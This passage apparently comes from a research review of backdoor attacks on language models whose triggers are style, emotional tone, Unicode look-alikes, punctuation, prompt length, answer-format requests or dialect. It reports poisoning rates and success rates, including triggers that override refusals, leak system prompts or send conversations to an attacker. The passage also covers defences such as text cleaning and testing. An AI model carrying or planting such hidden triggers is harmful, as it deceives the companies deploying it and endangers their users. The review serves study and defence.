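The success rate for the most common structure is still surprisingly high, given that about 32% of the ordinary training sentences already had it. If BERT had reacted to the structure alone, it should also have mislabelled most of the ordinary negative sentences with that structure. Assuming that half of the ordinary sentences with it were negative, clean accuracy would have fallen by about 14 percentage points, but it was only about 4 points lower than with the rarest structure. BERT was probably also reacting to other traces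 of the rewriting program, such as its typical vocabulary. Separating these traces from the structure would require testing BERT on sentences that people had written with the same structure, not only on the program's rewrites.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) focused on preserving a sentence's harmful meaning when rewriting it, because an attacker who wants to get an abusive message past a filter needs it to remain abusive. Their attack, LISM, rewrites each sentence separately in the trigger style, so the poisoned examples share almost no distinctive words. They report that it worked on five model architectures and three security-related tasks.

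*Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models*, a master's thesis by Schram (2024), used a rare verb tense, the future perfect continuous ("by noon I will have been waiting for two hours"), as its trigger. The attack on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, succeeded 95.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and every time at 1%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1%. Schram also fine-tuned Llama 2, a chat model, to refuse to translate into Italian, and then made the tense override the refusal. This worked in at most 76.8% of cases, and Schram concludes that the attack on chat models needs improvement before it is practical.

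### Six styles in chat models

A chat model writes long answers instead of choosing a label, so an attacker has to fit the target output into free text. BadStyle, an attack by Wei and colleagues from April 2026, does this by adding a sentence with a link to an otherwise proper answer. They used a language model to rewrite text in six trigger styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. In a comparison on 200 news articles, its rewrites were more fluent than those of the program used in the 2021 study, and they worked better as triggers.

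Only the tests that put the style rule in a hidden system prompt cover all seven of the study's models. These tests measure how well a model recognises a style named in the prompt, and more capable models tend to do this better. On customer support tickets, biblical style triggered the hidden rule 31.5% of the time in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 90% in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shakespearean style triggered it 3% of the time in GPT-3.5 and 88.5% in GPT-4.

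Wei and colleagues planted a learned trigger in four of the models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on general requests at a poisoning rate of 20%, then tested them on 200 support tickets, a kind of text not in the fine-tuning data. Biblical style was the most dependable trigger, with an attack success rate of 97% to 100% across the four models and a false trigger rate of at most 2.5%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know what a company will use the model for.

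These strong results appear to depend on an addition to the training objective. When Wei and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, most of the styles failed as triggers in the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. The table shows this model's results for all six styles.

| Style | Success on general requests, ordinary fine-tuning | Success on general requests, extra loss | Success on tickets | False triggers on tickets |
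|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 50.5% | 96.0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Poetic | 10.5% | 73.5% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Shakespearean | 11.0% | 94.0% | 97.5% | 3.5% |
| Informal | 8.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Legal | 2.0% | 63.0% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Step-by-step | 1.5% | 94.0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over every token in the response. For an answer of *N* tokens followed by an added sentence of *K* tokens, this is

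$$L=\frac{1}{N+K}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i+\sum_{j=1}^{K}b_j\right)$$

where *aᵢ* is the loss on each token of the answer and *bⱼ* the loss on each token of the added sentence. If the answer has 285 tokens and the sentence has 15, the sentence accounts for only 5% of the tokens. The model also needs to decide only once whether to begin the sentence, since the remaining words are easy to predict after the first. The training signal for that decision is therefore weak. The extra loss strengthens it by rewarding the sentence separately after triggered prompts and penalising it after ordinary ones.

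This explanation is incomplete, because a rare word worked as a trigger in 98.5% of cases in the same model, with the same added sentence and ordinary fine-tuning. The weak signal was enough for the model to learn a simple cue but not a style. The results also depended heavily on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave success rates between 58% and 92.5% for the six styles in the other three models, including Mistral, which is about the same size as LLaMA-3.1.

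An attacker who supplies only data can't add the extra loss, so whether the style trigger works would depend heavily on which model the company chose.

Success rates also varied between training runs. To test a detection method, Wei and colleagues trained each backdoor ten times. In LLaMA-3.1, biblical style averaged 68% over these runs, compared with 96% in the main results, and informal style averaged 49%, compared with 90.5%. In Phi-4, however, biblical style averaged 94%, close to its main result. The success rate from one training run can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate from another.

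### Triggers that go off by accident

The legal-style backdoor in LLaMA-3.1 activated on 90% of the tickets in legal prose, but also on 73.5% of the ordinary tickets, far too many for it to stay hidden. On the general requests, the same style had a false trigger rate of only 13%, so a tester who used only those requests would have badly underestimated the problem.

This is probably because support tickets already resemble legal prose. People often write formally to a company about a fault or a refund, using complete sentences and describing carefully what they want. In the other three models, the legal-style trigger fired on between 11% and 16.5% of ordinary tickets, again more than the biblical-style trigger did. The hidden-prompt tests, which involved no fine-tuning, showed a similar problem in GPT-3.5, where legal style had a false trigger rate of 26.5%. The rate was zero in GPT-4, which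 evidently distinguished legal prose from ordinary tickets more accurately.

Wei and colleagues also tested an older attack for comparison, and its results were more extreme. Its trigger is text that ChatGPT has rewritten without being asked for any particular style. The resulting prose is polished but otherwise unremarkable, and in three of the four fine-tuned models, between 73.5% and 97.5% of ordinary tickets set off the attack.

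A trigger whose style is close to everyday writing is therefore likely to fire by accident, but what counts as everyday depends on where the company uses the model. Informal style had a false trigger rate of between 2% and 9.5% on tickets, though it might seem the most ordinary of the six. The rate would probably be higher in an app where people chat with friends. A legal trigger would fire by accident even more often in a law firm's assistant than at a support desk.

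The extra loss may have contributed too. When the trigger was the fixed sentence "I watched this 3D movie", the backdoor in LLaMA-3.1 activated on 36.5% of ordinary tickets, which are very unlikely to have contained that sentence. On the general requests, adding the extra loss had raised the false trigger rate from 1.5% to 19.5% for the fixed sentence and from 1% to 13% for legal style. Training a model hard to produce the backdoor's added sentence can make it do so without the trigger. But with the same model and extra loss, the backdoors triggered by biblical and step-by-step style activated on only 2.5% of tickets, so the loss alone does not explain the result for legal style.

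*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes a trade-off for attackers. Distinctive styles such as biblical prose may make more effective triggers, but they are easier to spot as outliers. For example, an employee who reads a support ticket written in biblical prose will probably remember it. Legal prose would attract no attention, but many innocent customers write that way and could set off the trigger by accident.

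Even biblical style could expose the attacker in the train company example, because its false trigger rate on tickets is up to 2.5% and a rate of 1.2% would be enough to do so.

### Emotional tone

In May 2026, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* described an attack called Paraesthesia, in which the trigger is the feeling a prompt conveys. The researchers sorted emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are into four broad tones, which are hostile, cold, enthusiastic and humble. In the train company example, a hostile version of the refund request might be "Are you people USELESS? Tell me how to get my money back, NOW!" The target output was a fixed reply that thanks the user and adds that humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence.

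The attacker in this study supplies data but has no control over training. Altering 1% of the instructions, or 364 of about 36,400, was enough for the attack to work. In the main tests, on four models with seven billion parameters each, the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on general instructions and at least 98.25% of the time on two classification tasks. Three further models, with eight or nine billion parameters, gave similar results on instructions. On the smaller classification dataset, 55 altered questions were enough for the attack to work every time in all four main models.

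The researchers also tested the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer* as a trigger in the four main models, again at a poisoning rate of 1%. The trigger succeeded at least 96.75% of the time on general instructions. Models of this size can therefore learn quite abstract triggers from a small share of the data, at least when the target is a fixed reply.

The evidence that the poisoned models remained helpful is weaker. For general instructions, the study counts an answer as correct only if it closely resembles a single reference answer. The clean version of Llama 2 scored 18.4% and the poisoned version 18.0%. The similar scores are reassuring, but this measure marks more than 80% of the clean model's answers as wrong, so it could miss many changes in quality.

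The first of two controls tests what the backdoor reacts to. The researchers rewrote 200 requests in each of the four tones, then rewrote those emotional versions to remove the emotion but keep the meaning. The neutral originals never triggered the backdoor, the emotional versions triggered it between 93% and 99% of the time, and the versions with the emotion removed never did. This rules out the possibility that the model was reacting to rewritten text in general, which the *Hidden Killer* results leave open.

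The second control varies capitals, repeated punctuation and emojis, which often accompany strong emotion. The researchers added these to 500 neutral requests and removed them from emotional ones. The table gives averages for the four main models.

| Prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% |
| Neutral, with capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral, with emojis | 31.0% |
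| Neutral, with all three | 45.3% |
| Emotional, with all three removed | 93.1% |
| Emotional, unchanged | 98.4% |

Removing the surface features made little difference, so the backdoor doesn't need them. But together, without emotional wording, they triggered it in 45.3% of neutral requests on average, and in 65.6% for Qwen2.5, which contradicts the study's claim that they cannot trigger it alone. The backdoor responds mainly to emotional wording, but also to some of the surface features that came with it.

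Neither control separates a hostile tone from hostile words. Removing the capitals and emojis leaves the swear words and impatient phrases in place, and removing the emotion also removes them. The model might therefore be responding to a broad vocabulary of emotional words and phrases. Researchers could test this with angry prompts that contain none of the words common in the poisoned examples, or with calm prompts that contain swear words.

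The researchers also examined Llama 2's hidden states for the same requests in neutral, emotional and de-emotionalised form. They used t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar lists close together. The emotional requests formed separate clusters, while the de-emotionalised ones largely overlapped with the neutral originals. This separation appeared in a model without a backdoor, so a backdoor could build on an existing signal, as Yang's results for dialect also suggest.

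The clusters alone don't prove that the backdoor uses this signal. t-SNE maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the study did not block the emotional signal to see whether the backdoor stopped working. The size of the shift in the hidden states also poorly predicted how often the backdoor worked. Of the four tones, the humble one was the most similar to the neutral originals, but it still triggered the backdoor 98% of the time.

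### Would anyone notice an angry prompt?

Like other style triggers, an emotional tone has no fixed word for a defence to search for. But many of the study's example prompts contain shouted commands and expletives, while most requests in the dataset the researchers poisoned are neutral tasks such as editing a sentence or suggesting a recipe. A person reading a sample that included an altered prompt would probably notice it.

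The replies are even more conspicuous, because hundreds of unrelated requests receive the same odd sentence about humanity and AI. Anyone who sorted the data by answer would find them quickly. This is a weakness of the target output rather than the emotional trigger, but the reported results apply to the two together.

Earlier studies tested whether human readers could spot the triggers. For biblical style, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned reviews with 160 normal ones and asked people to pick out those altered by a machine. The readers scored 15 on a 0-to-100 scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 85 when the trigger was inserted rare words. The emotional-tone study reports no such test, so its claim that the trigger is inconspicuous rests on automatic filters.

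On a support desk, by contrast, an angry message would not seem unusual, but genuine customers would set off the backdoor. Legal prose has the same problem. The study's neutral prompts never set off the backdoor, but its tests did not include messages from people who were really annoyed. Its figures for emojis suggest that even cheerful customers could be affected. A humble tone would look less suspicious than a hostile one in training data, but many polite people also write that way.

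### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in so many respects that their success rates are not directly comparable. The table sets out four of the main results.

| Study and trigger | Model size | Poisoned examples | Target output | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, sentence structure | 110 million | 20%, about 1,400 reviews | Wrong label | 98.2% |
| Schram, verb tense | 65 million | 0.5% | Wrong label | 95.8% |
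| Wei and colleagues, biblical style | 7 to 14 billion | 20%, roughly 100 requests | Added sentence | 97% to 100% on tickets |
| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, emotional tone | 7 to 9 billion | 1%, 364 instructions | Fixed reply | 98.75% to 99.75% on instructions |

The emotional-tone study had a twentieth of the poisoning rate of Wei and colleagues' biblical-style study but used more poisoned examples. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on a small set drawn from 500 requests, so their 20% rate amounts to about 100 poisoned examples, compared with 364 in the emotional-tone study. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, although they tested fixed phrases. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that models learn emotional triggers more easily than biblical style.

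The target outputs also differ in how hard they are to learn. A fixed reply makes up most or all of the response, so nearly every token in a poisoned example trains the backdoor, whereas an added sentence is a small part of a long answer. This may explain why the emotional trigger worked with ordinary fine-tuning, while most of BadStyle's triggers needed the extra loss in LLaMA-3.1. Differences in the two studies' models, amounts of data and training settings could also have contributed.

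A style trigger that outperforms a rare word in one experiment may not do so in another, because the word's success rate can depend heavily on the experimental settings. Under ordinary fine-tuning, an inserted word worked in at least 91.5% of cases in all four of Wei and colleagues' models. In the emotional-tone study, a different inserted word worked in no more than 1% of cases on general instructions, though it usually worked on the classification tasks.

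It is also hard to predict how these triggers would work in much larger models. None of the four studies in the table trained one into a model with more than 14 billion parameters. In *Hidden Killer*, BERT recognised the trigger structure with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for an older type of neural network, and the attack worked better on BERT. More capable models may be more vulnerable because they recognise subtle features more reliably. They may also distinguish the trigger from similar ordinary writing more accurately, as GPT-4 did in the hidden-prompt tests, which would make the backdoor harder to notice.

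The biggest gap is that none of these studies trained a chat model to give dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon, when a prompt arrived in a certain style. Their triggers mostly produced wrong labels, added sentences or fixed replies. Dangerous help would probably be harder to train, because a backdoor would have to overcome the refusals that safety training instils, whereas safety training doesn't specifically discourage adding a link to an answer. Useful dangerous help also differs from one request to the next, so the model could not just memorise a sentence.

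Schram's translation experiment comes closest to testing whether a style trigger can unlock dangerous help, because the trigger had to override a refusal. Its best success rate was 76.8%, well below the 100% that the same tense achieved with a classifier. But the refusal came from a single round of fine-tuning on a harmless task, and commercial chat models receive much more safety training. Developers therefore can't use the high success rates for added sentences and fixed replies to estimate how often a style trigger would unlock dangerous help.

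The simpler targets can still cause harm. A link in a trusted company's reply can lead customers to a fraudulent site, and a wrong label is serious when the classifier is a safety filter. Qi and colleagues poisoned a hate speech detector so that it labelled 90.7% of hateful messages as clean once they were rewritten in biblical style. The *Hidden Killer* attack, which used sentence structure as the trigger, got 99.2% of offensive messages past another detector. Some of the messages may have become less offensive when rewritten, and neither study reports how often an unpoisoned detector would have passed the same rewrites.

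## Typography and layout as planted triggers

The backdoor keyed to emotional tone also reacted to emojis and capitals. An attacker can choose such surface features as the trigger, so that the refund request keeps every word and only its characters, punctuation, layout or length change. The evidence for these triggers is uneven, because most experiments with characters and punctuation used classifiers, while recent studies of chat models concentrate on the length of the prompt and the kind of answer the user asks for. According to Cheng and colleagues, most research on text backdoors in general also used classifiers.

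### From characters to tokens

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbered characters. The Unicode standard assigns different numbers to the Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е", which look the same in most typefaces. A program called a tokeniser groups the characters into tokens, and the model receives only the tokens' numbers. Two strings that look identical to a reader can therefore be quite different inputs to the model.

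The table shows five versions of the word "refund". The byte counts are for UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text. Many chat models' tokenisers build tokens from these bytes. The last column shows the effect of NFKC, a standard clean-up procedure for Unicode text.

| Version | On screen | Characters | Bytes | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | refund | 6 | 6 | unchanged |
| All capitals | REFUND | 6 | 6 | unchanged |
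| Cyrillic "е" | refund | 6 | 7 | unchanged |
| Zero-width space after "re" | refund | 7 | 9 | unchanged |
| Full-width letters | ｒｅｆｕｎｄ | 6 | 18 | refund |

A tokeniser might use one token for the plain word and several for each of the other versions. The model may still interpret them all correctly, especially the capitals, which are common in its training data, but it can also learn to respond to them differently.

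NFKC replaces characters that Unicode lists as variants of other characters. For example, it turns full-width letters, which are designed to line up with Chinese and Japanese characters, into ordinary letters. It leaves the Cyrillic "е" unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, and the zero-width space unchanged because it has no listed equivalent. NFKC can also remove meaning from text, as when it turns "x²" into "x2".

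The other three versions need separate treatment. Lower-casing removes the capitals, but it also turns "US" into "us". Deleting zero-width spaces is mostly harmless in English, but normal Persian spelling uses a related invisible character. Unicode publishes a list of look-alike characters that groups the Latin "e" with the Cyrillic "е" and several others. Replacing every Cyrillic "е" would garble Russian text, so it is safer to flag words that mix alphabets.

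### Look-alike and invisible characters

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, used Unicode's list of look-alike characters to attack a BERT model that detects toxic comments. They replaced a few characters in some toxic training comments and labelled those comments harmless. At a poisoning rate of 3%, three replaced characters at the start of a comment got 98.7% of toxic comments past the detector, and a single one got 83.7% past. With three characters, poisoning 87 comments, or 0.3% of the data, was enough to get 97.9% past. The detector remained as accurate as before on ordinary comments.

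BERT's tokeniser could not match words containing look-alike characters, such as Cyrillic letters, to its vocabulary, so it replaced each one with its token for unknown words, and this token became the trigger. Many emojis are also missing from BERT's vocabulary and could set off the backdoor by accident. Most chat models use tokenisers that work from bytes and can represent any character, so the same substitution would produce a specific, rare sequence of tokens, which should make accidental triggering less likely. The researchers concede that a spelling checker could filter out the look-alikes, though it would be slow and might delete some that belong in mathematical formulas.

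*BadNL* (2020) listed invisible characters, such as zero-width and control characters, as possible triggers for text models. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tests whether models follow hidden instructions, notes that some invisible characters reach language models as distinct tokens. *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026) describes a chat model fine-tuned to answer harmful questions hidden in invisible characters, but these characters encode the whole question as well as triggering the behaviour. There is little evidence on invisible characters used only as a trigger in chat models.

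### Punctuation, capitals and asterisks

Punctuation triggers are harder to remove from text, because every mark has ordinary uses. *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a trigger made by replacing a text's existing punctuation with a particular sequence of marks. In news stories, one mark was replaced with an exclamation mark and the next with a question mark. With 10% of the training data poisoned, BERT gave stories containing the trigger the attacker's label 99.9% of the time and lost no accuracy on ordinary stories. The researchers also attacked a BERT model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. They poisoned 400 passages, or 2.1%, and the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time.

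People found the altered punctuation difficult to spot. Readers shown 40 poisoned stories and 160 clean ones classified 78.3% correctly, slightly below the 80% they would have scored by calling every story clean. When the trigger was an inserted rare word, they classified 90.3% correctly.

The trigger sequence was rare in news, but it would be common in messages to a support desk, such as "My train never came! Can I have a refund?"

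Few studies have planted letter case or spacing as a trigger. Capitals could not work as a trigger in the version of BERT that Sheng and colleagues used, because its tokeniser converts all text to lower case. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the closest recent work on case, tests whether an instruction to answer in capitals becomes a trigger by accident. It does not cover triggers planted by an attacker or the letter case of the user's text.

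Many people format prompts in Markdown, which puts asterisks around a word to emphasise it. In *SABER*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) used these asterisks as a trigger in CodeLlama-7B, which they trained to write reasoning steps for a second model to follow when writing code. In the poisoned examples, a key word had asterisks around it and the steps contained a reversed comparison. A request for the \*maximum\* of a list could then produce a program that returns the minimum.

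At a poisoning rate of 6%, or 540 examples, the asterisk attack succeeded 81% of the time on one test set and 73% on another. These percentages probably come from only 21 and 22 cases, since all the success rates reported for the first set are multiples of 1/21 and those for the second are multiples of 1/22. The attack would then have succeeded in 17 of 21 cases and 16 of 22, and its lead of 4.8 percentage points over inserted rare words on the first set would be a single case. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it succeeded in about three of the 21 cases and one of the 22.

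Evidence on larger layout features, such as lists, headings and line breaks, is even more limited. BadStyle's step-by-step style comes closest to testing these, but it changes the wording as well as the layout.

### Prompt length

The length of a prompt can be a trigger even when its characters, wording and layout are ordinary. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted this trigger in four chat models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Olmo families, with roughly four to seven billion parameters each. They tried three rules, in which the backdoor activated above a certain number of tokens, within a range, or at one exact length. When the models sorted news stories, all three rules worked at least 96% of the time. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

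Wen and colleagues also backdoored a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The model revealed even system prompts that were not in its training data, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt was present. The leak rate rose gradually around the threshold, from 15% at 60 tokens to 55% at 63 and 100% at 67.

In another test, the trigger was the length of the whole conversation, so a user could activate it just by continuing to chat. The target output was a command for an email tool to send the conversation to the attacker. The model produced a correct command in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of the 32 trials with at least 700 tokens.

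To find out how the model detects length, the researchers changed the position numbers that it receives along with the tokens. Models of this type compare two tokens mainly by the distance between their positions. Adding a constant *c* to every position leaves this distance unchanged, while multiplying every position by *k* stretches it:

$$(i+c)-(j+c)=i-j,\qquad ki-kj=k(i-j)$$

The researchers added a constant to the token positions in news stories of 30 to 60 tokens, and separately multiplied them, using a backdoor that activates at 90 tokens. The attacker's label was one of four news categories, so the model gave it to 24.2% of these short stories even with their positions unchanged. Adding a constant did not change that figure. Doubling the positions, which makes a 50-token story span as much as one of 99 tokens, raised it to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The trigger is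 therefore the distance between tokens, not the number of tokens.

Even on its most aggressive setting, a tool that deletes surprising words reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 90.5%. This drop occurred only because the deletions made some inputs too short.

A backdoor that activates at 90 tokens would affect most detailed complaints to the train company. This would help an attacker steal conversations but make the attack easier to discover. When the researchers added 100 ordinary long examples with correct labels to the training data, the minimum-length rule still worked 94.9% of the time, while the exact-length rule's success rate fell to 78.1%.

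Length in tokens also depends on how people write. A tokeniser usually splits unusual spellings into more tokens, so two customers who write the same number of words could fall on different sides of the threshold.

### Requests about the answer

Users often tell a chat model what form its answer should take, for example "in under 50 words" or "in French". He, Jiang and colleagues used such requests as triggers in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (2025). Their attack, BrieFool, trains a model to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply when the user also asks for a short answer. This is more direct evidence than Schram's translation experiment that a planted trigger can override refusals.

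The researchers fine-tuned three models on about 2,000 examples, varying the share that was poisoned. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests that came with a length limit.

| Poisoning rate | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 57.5% | 38.1% | 59.8% |
| 3% | 85.3% | 75.3% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 92.9% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
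| 10% | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.8% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, which is only about 100 examples, the models complied with less than 4% of harmful requests that had no length limit, so their safety training still mostly worked without that trigger. Requiring a set number of sentences, a set number of paragraphs, an answer in French or an answer in the active voice also worked as a trigger.

A request for a short answer differs from the other triggers in this section because it is part of what the prompt means. Prompts with and without the request are therefore not matched pairs, and the trigger is hard to remove by rewriting. Translating prompts into Chinese and back reduced BrieFool's success on GPT-3.5-turbo only from 94.3% to 88.0%, because the translated prompts still asked for a short answer. The same process reduced the success of an attack triggered by a fixed short word from 53.3% to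 12.4%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, trained models to answer some requests for brevity with long summaries. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters to summarise legal cases, and taught them to write short summaries when the instruction began with "Tersely". In 2% of those examples, they changed the word to "Briefly" and supplied a long summary. The poisoned models also wrote long summaries for many synonyms of "briefly". Clean models, which had learned only "Tersely", also wrote noticeably longer summaries for its synonyms, but the effect was much stronger in the poisoned models.

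The harm here is financial, since some providers charge five times as much per output token as per prompt token. In a related test on four models with up to 12 billion parameters, Li, Yang and colleagues used a neutral phrase before the instruction as the trigger. The phrase made summaries of legal cases six to seven times as long, but they remained faithful to the source.

### Cleaning and testing

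A company can remove most character triggers before a prompt reaches the model. English-speaking customers have little reason to put a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space inside "refund", so replacing the letter or deleting the space affects almost nobody. The company must clean the training data in the same way, or poisoned examples may remain and teach the model to misbehave.

The company can remove asterisks from prompts with little harm, but triggers based on layout, length or requests about the answer are harder to remove. Removing line breaks and indentation would break any Python code in a prompt. Shortening a long complaint would delete some of what the customer wrote, and ignoring a request for a short answer would make the assistant less useful. The company can only test how the model behaves when these features are present. Wen and colleagues suggest sending similar prompts of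 different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour.

Ordinary users would soon complain if answers were several times too long. BrieFool avoids this problem because its bad behaviour requires a harmful request as well as a request for a short answer. Customers who ask for a short answer about refunds would notice nothing wrong, and the model would refuse more than 96% of harmful requests in a standard safety test without a length limit.

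## Dialect as a trigger

Speakers of a dialect can trigger a backdoor keyed to it by asking ordinary questions, so no attacker is needed to set it off.

African American English (AAE) has more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. The table lists a few of the best-known features of its grammar, with their equivalents in Standard American English (SAE).

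| Feature | AAE | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Be" for habits | He be late. | He is usually late. |
| No "is" or "are" | He late. | He is late. |
| Several negatives for one negation | I ain't see nobody. | I didn't see anybody. |
| Stressed "been" | She BEEN married. | She has been married for a long time. |
| No "-s" on the verb | She take the train. | She takes the train. |

In the 1960s the linguist William Labov showed that speakers of African American English (AAE) leave out "is" only where speakers of Standard American English (SAE) could shorten it. SAE allows "He's late", so AAE allows "He late", but neither "I know how late he's" in SAE nor "I know how late he" in AAE is allowed. AAE features are optional, so the same person may write "He late" in one message and "He's late" in the next.

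A dialect's grammatical cues can appear in questions about refunds, medicine or anything else, which makes dialect a plausible trigger. The grammar also makes matched pairs harder to write. For example, translating "He be late" as "He is late" changes the meaning, so the two prompts no longer differ only in style.

### Stereotyped answers to AAE prompts

Abbas and colleagues tested African American English (AAE) as a trigger in July 2025. They listed ten stereotypes about Black Americans, such as criminality and laziness, and used GPT-4o to write AAE prompts with toxic answers that expressed those stereotypes. They mixed these examples into Dolly-15k, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions with ordinary answers, and fine-tuned small chat models on the mixture. Some runs used about 4,000 of the ordinary examples with 4, 40 or 200 poisoned ones, for poisoning rates of 0.1%, 1% and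 5%. The other runs used all 15,000 with 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones.

The researchers then gave each model AAE prompts and their SAE versions. They scored the answers with Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. The study's figures are probably averages of these scores multiplied by 100. The table shows the results for two Llama 3.2 models, with one billion (1B) and three billion (3B) parameters.

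| Ordinary examples | Poisoned examples | 1B, AAE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| About 4,000 | 4 (0.1%) | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| About 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| About 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 (0.33%) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 15,000 | 100 (0.66%) | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
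| 15,000 | 200 (1.31%) | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Every poisoned model in the table gave more toxic answers to AAE prompts than to SAE ones. Abbas and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. Across all four models, answers to AAE prompts were more toxic in 21 of 24 poisoned conditions, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. Qwen sometimes answered in Chinese, which the researchers say lowered its toxicity scores.

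Their other conclusions are weaker. They describe SAE prompts as largely unaffected, but at a poisoning rate of 5% the 1B model's toxicity on SAE prompts rose from 0.30 to 11.50, a factor of about 38. Its toxicity on AAE prompts rose by a factor of about 40. The AAE answers were about twice as toxic as the SAE ones both before and after the poisoning, so in this run the model mostly became more toxic in general. After training on 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the same model scored 66.10 on AAE and 7.40 on SAE, which looks much more like the effect of a dialect trigger.

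The results don't show that larger models are more vulnerable, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that they are. On AAE prompts, the 3B model was more toxic than the 1B model in three of the six poisoned conditions and less toxic in the other three. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the 1B model scored 66.10 and the 3B model 2.43. In the same condition, Qwen scored 24.1 and Mistral, the largest of the four models, scored 19.95. Larger models may still be more vulnerable in general, as an earlier study that the researchers cite suggests.

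Adding more poisoned examples does not always make a model more toxic. The 1B model's scores on AAE prompts rise steadily with the number of poisoned examples in both halves of the table, but the 3B model's score falls from 16.58 with 50 poisoned examples to 1.45 with 100. The researchers suggest that model size, context length and how the trigger generalises may interact.

Chance is a simpler explanation for some of these changes, because the tests were probably small. GPT-4o also judged whether answers contained stereotypes, and all 13 of the resulting percentages in the study's text and tables are even numbers, which suggests 50 answers per condition. If the toxicity tests also used 50 prompts, one thoroughly toxic answer would add two points to an average, and the 3B model's scores of 1.45 and 2.43 would differ by less than that. The difference between 66.10 and 2.43 is much too large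 to be explained by a small test, but it could partly reflect variation between training runs, since the study gives only one figure per condition.

### Stereotypes without toxic words

Abbas and colleagues added the GPT-4o ratings because a toxicity score can miss a politely worded stereotype. Stereotypes were most common in the 3B model at a poisoning rate of 5%, appearing in 72% of its answers to AAE prompts. Qwen's toxicity on AAE prompts stayed below 1 at the four lowest poisoning rates, yet GPT-4o found stereotypes in 32% to 40% of its answers. The researchers conclude that ordinary toxicity detectors underestimate the harm.

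That is probably true, but the ratings are hard to interpret. Qwen's percentage rose only from 34% with 4 poisoned examples to 42% with 200. With 50 answers per condition, that difference could easily be chance. The tables of ratings cover only AAE prompts given to poisoned models, so they don't show how many stereotypes GPT-4o would have found in a clean model's answers or in answers to SAE prompts.

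The rating instructions could also have raised the numbers. They listed the ten stereotypes, and GPT-4o had to rate how biased each answer was towards Black people. It received the prompt along with the answer, so it could have rated an answer as more biased because the prompt was in AAE.

The poisoned models also gave racist answers, including slurs, to hostile requests that the clean models had refused. The poisoned examples contained no slurs, so the models had not simply memorised the slurs. Abbas and colleagues call dialect an "implicit jailbreak trigger", but they don't compare AAE and SAE versions of the hostile requests. The result is therefore better evidence that the fine-tuning weakened the models' safety training in general than that dialect triggered the racist answers.

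### The missing control

The most important control missing from the experiment is a model trained on the same toxic answers paired with SAE prompts. Without it, two explanations fit the results. The model may have learned to give toxic answers when a prompt is in AAE. Or it may have learned the stereotypes from the answers alone, and expressed them more often to AAE speakers because it already associated the dialect with Black people. In the second case, the dialect of the poisoned prompts would not matter.

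The control would separate the two. Let *T(p, d)* be a model's toxicity on test prompts in dialect *d* after training on poisoned prompts in dialect *p*. The effect of the trigger is then a difference between two gaps:

$$E=\big[T(\text{AAE},\text{AAE})-T(\text{AAE},\text{SAE})\big]-\big[T(\text{SAE},\text{AAE})-T(\text{SAE},\text{SAE})\big]$$

The experiment measured only the first gap, which for the 3B model at 5% is 35.07 − 4.47, or 30.6 points. If a model poisoned through SAE prompts had the same gap, *E* would be zero, and the 3B model would have learned nothing about dialect from the AAE prompts. If the SAE-poisoned model were more toxic on SAE prompts, the second gap would be negative and *E* would be more than 30.6.

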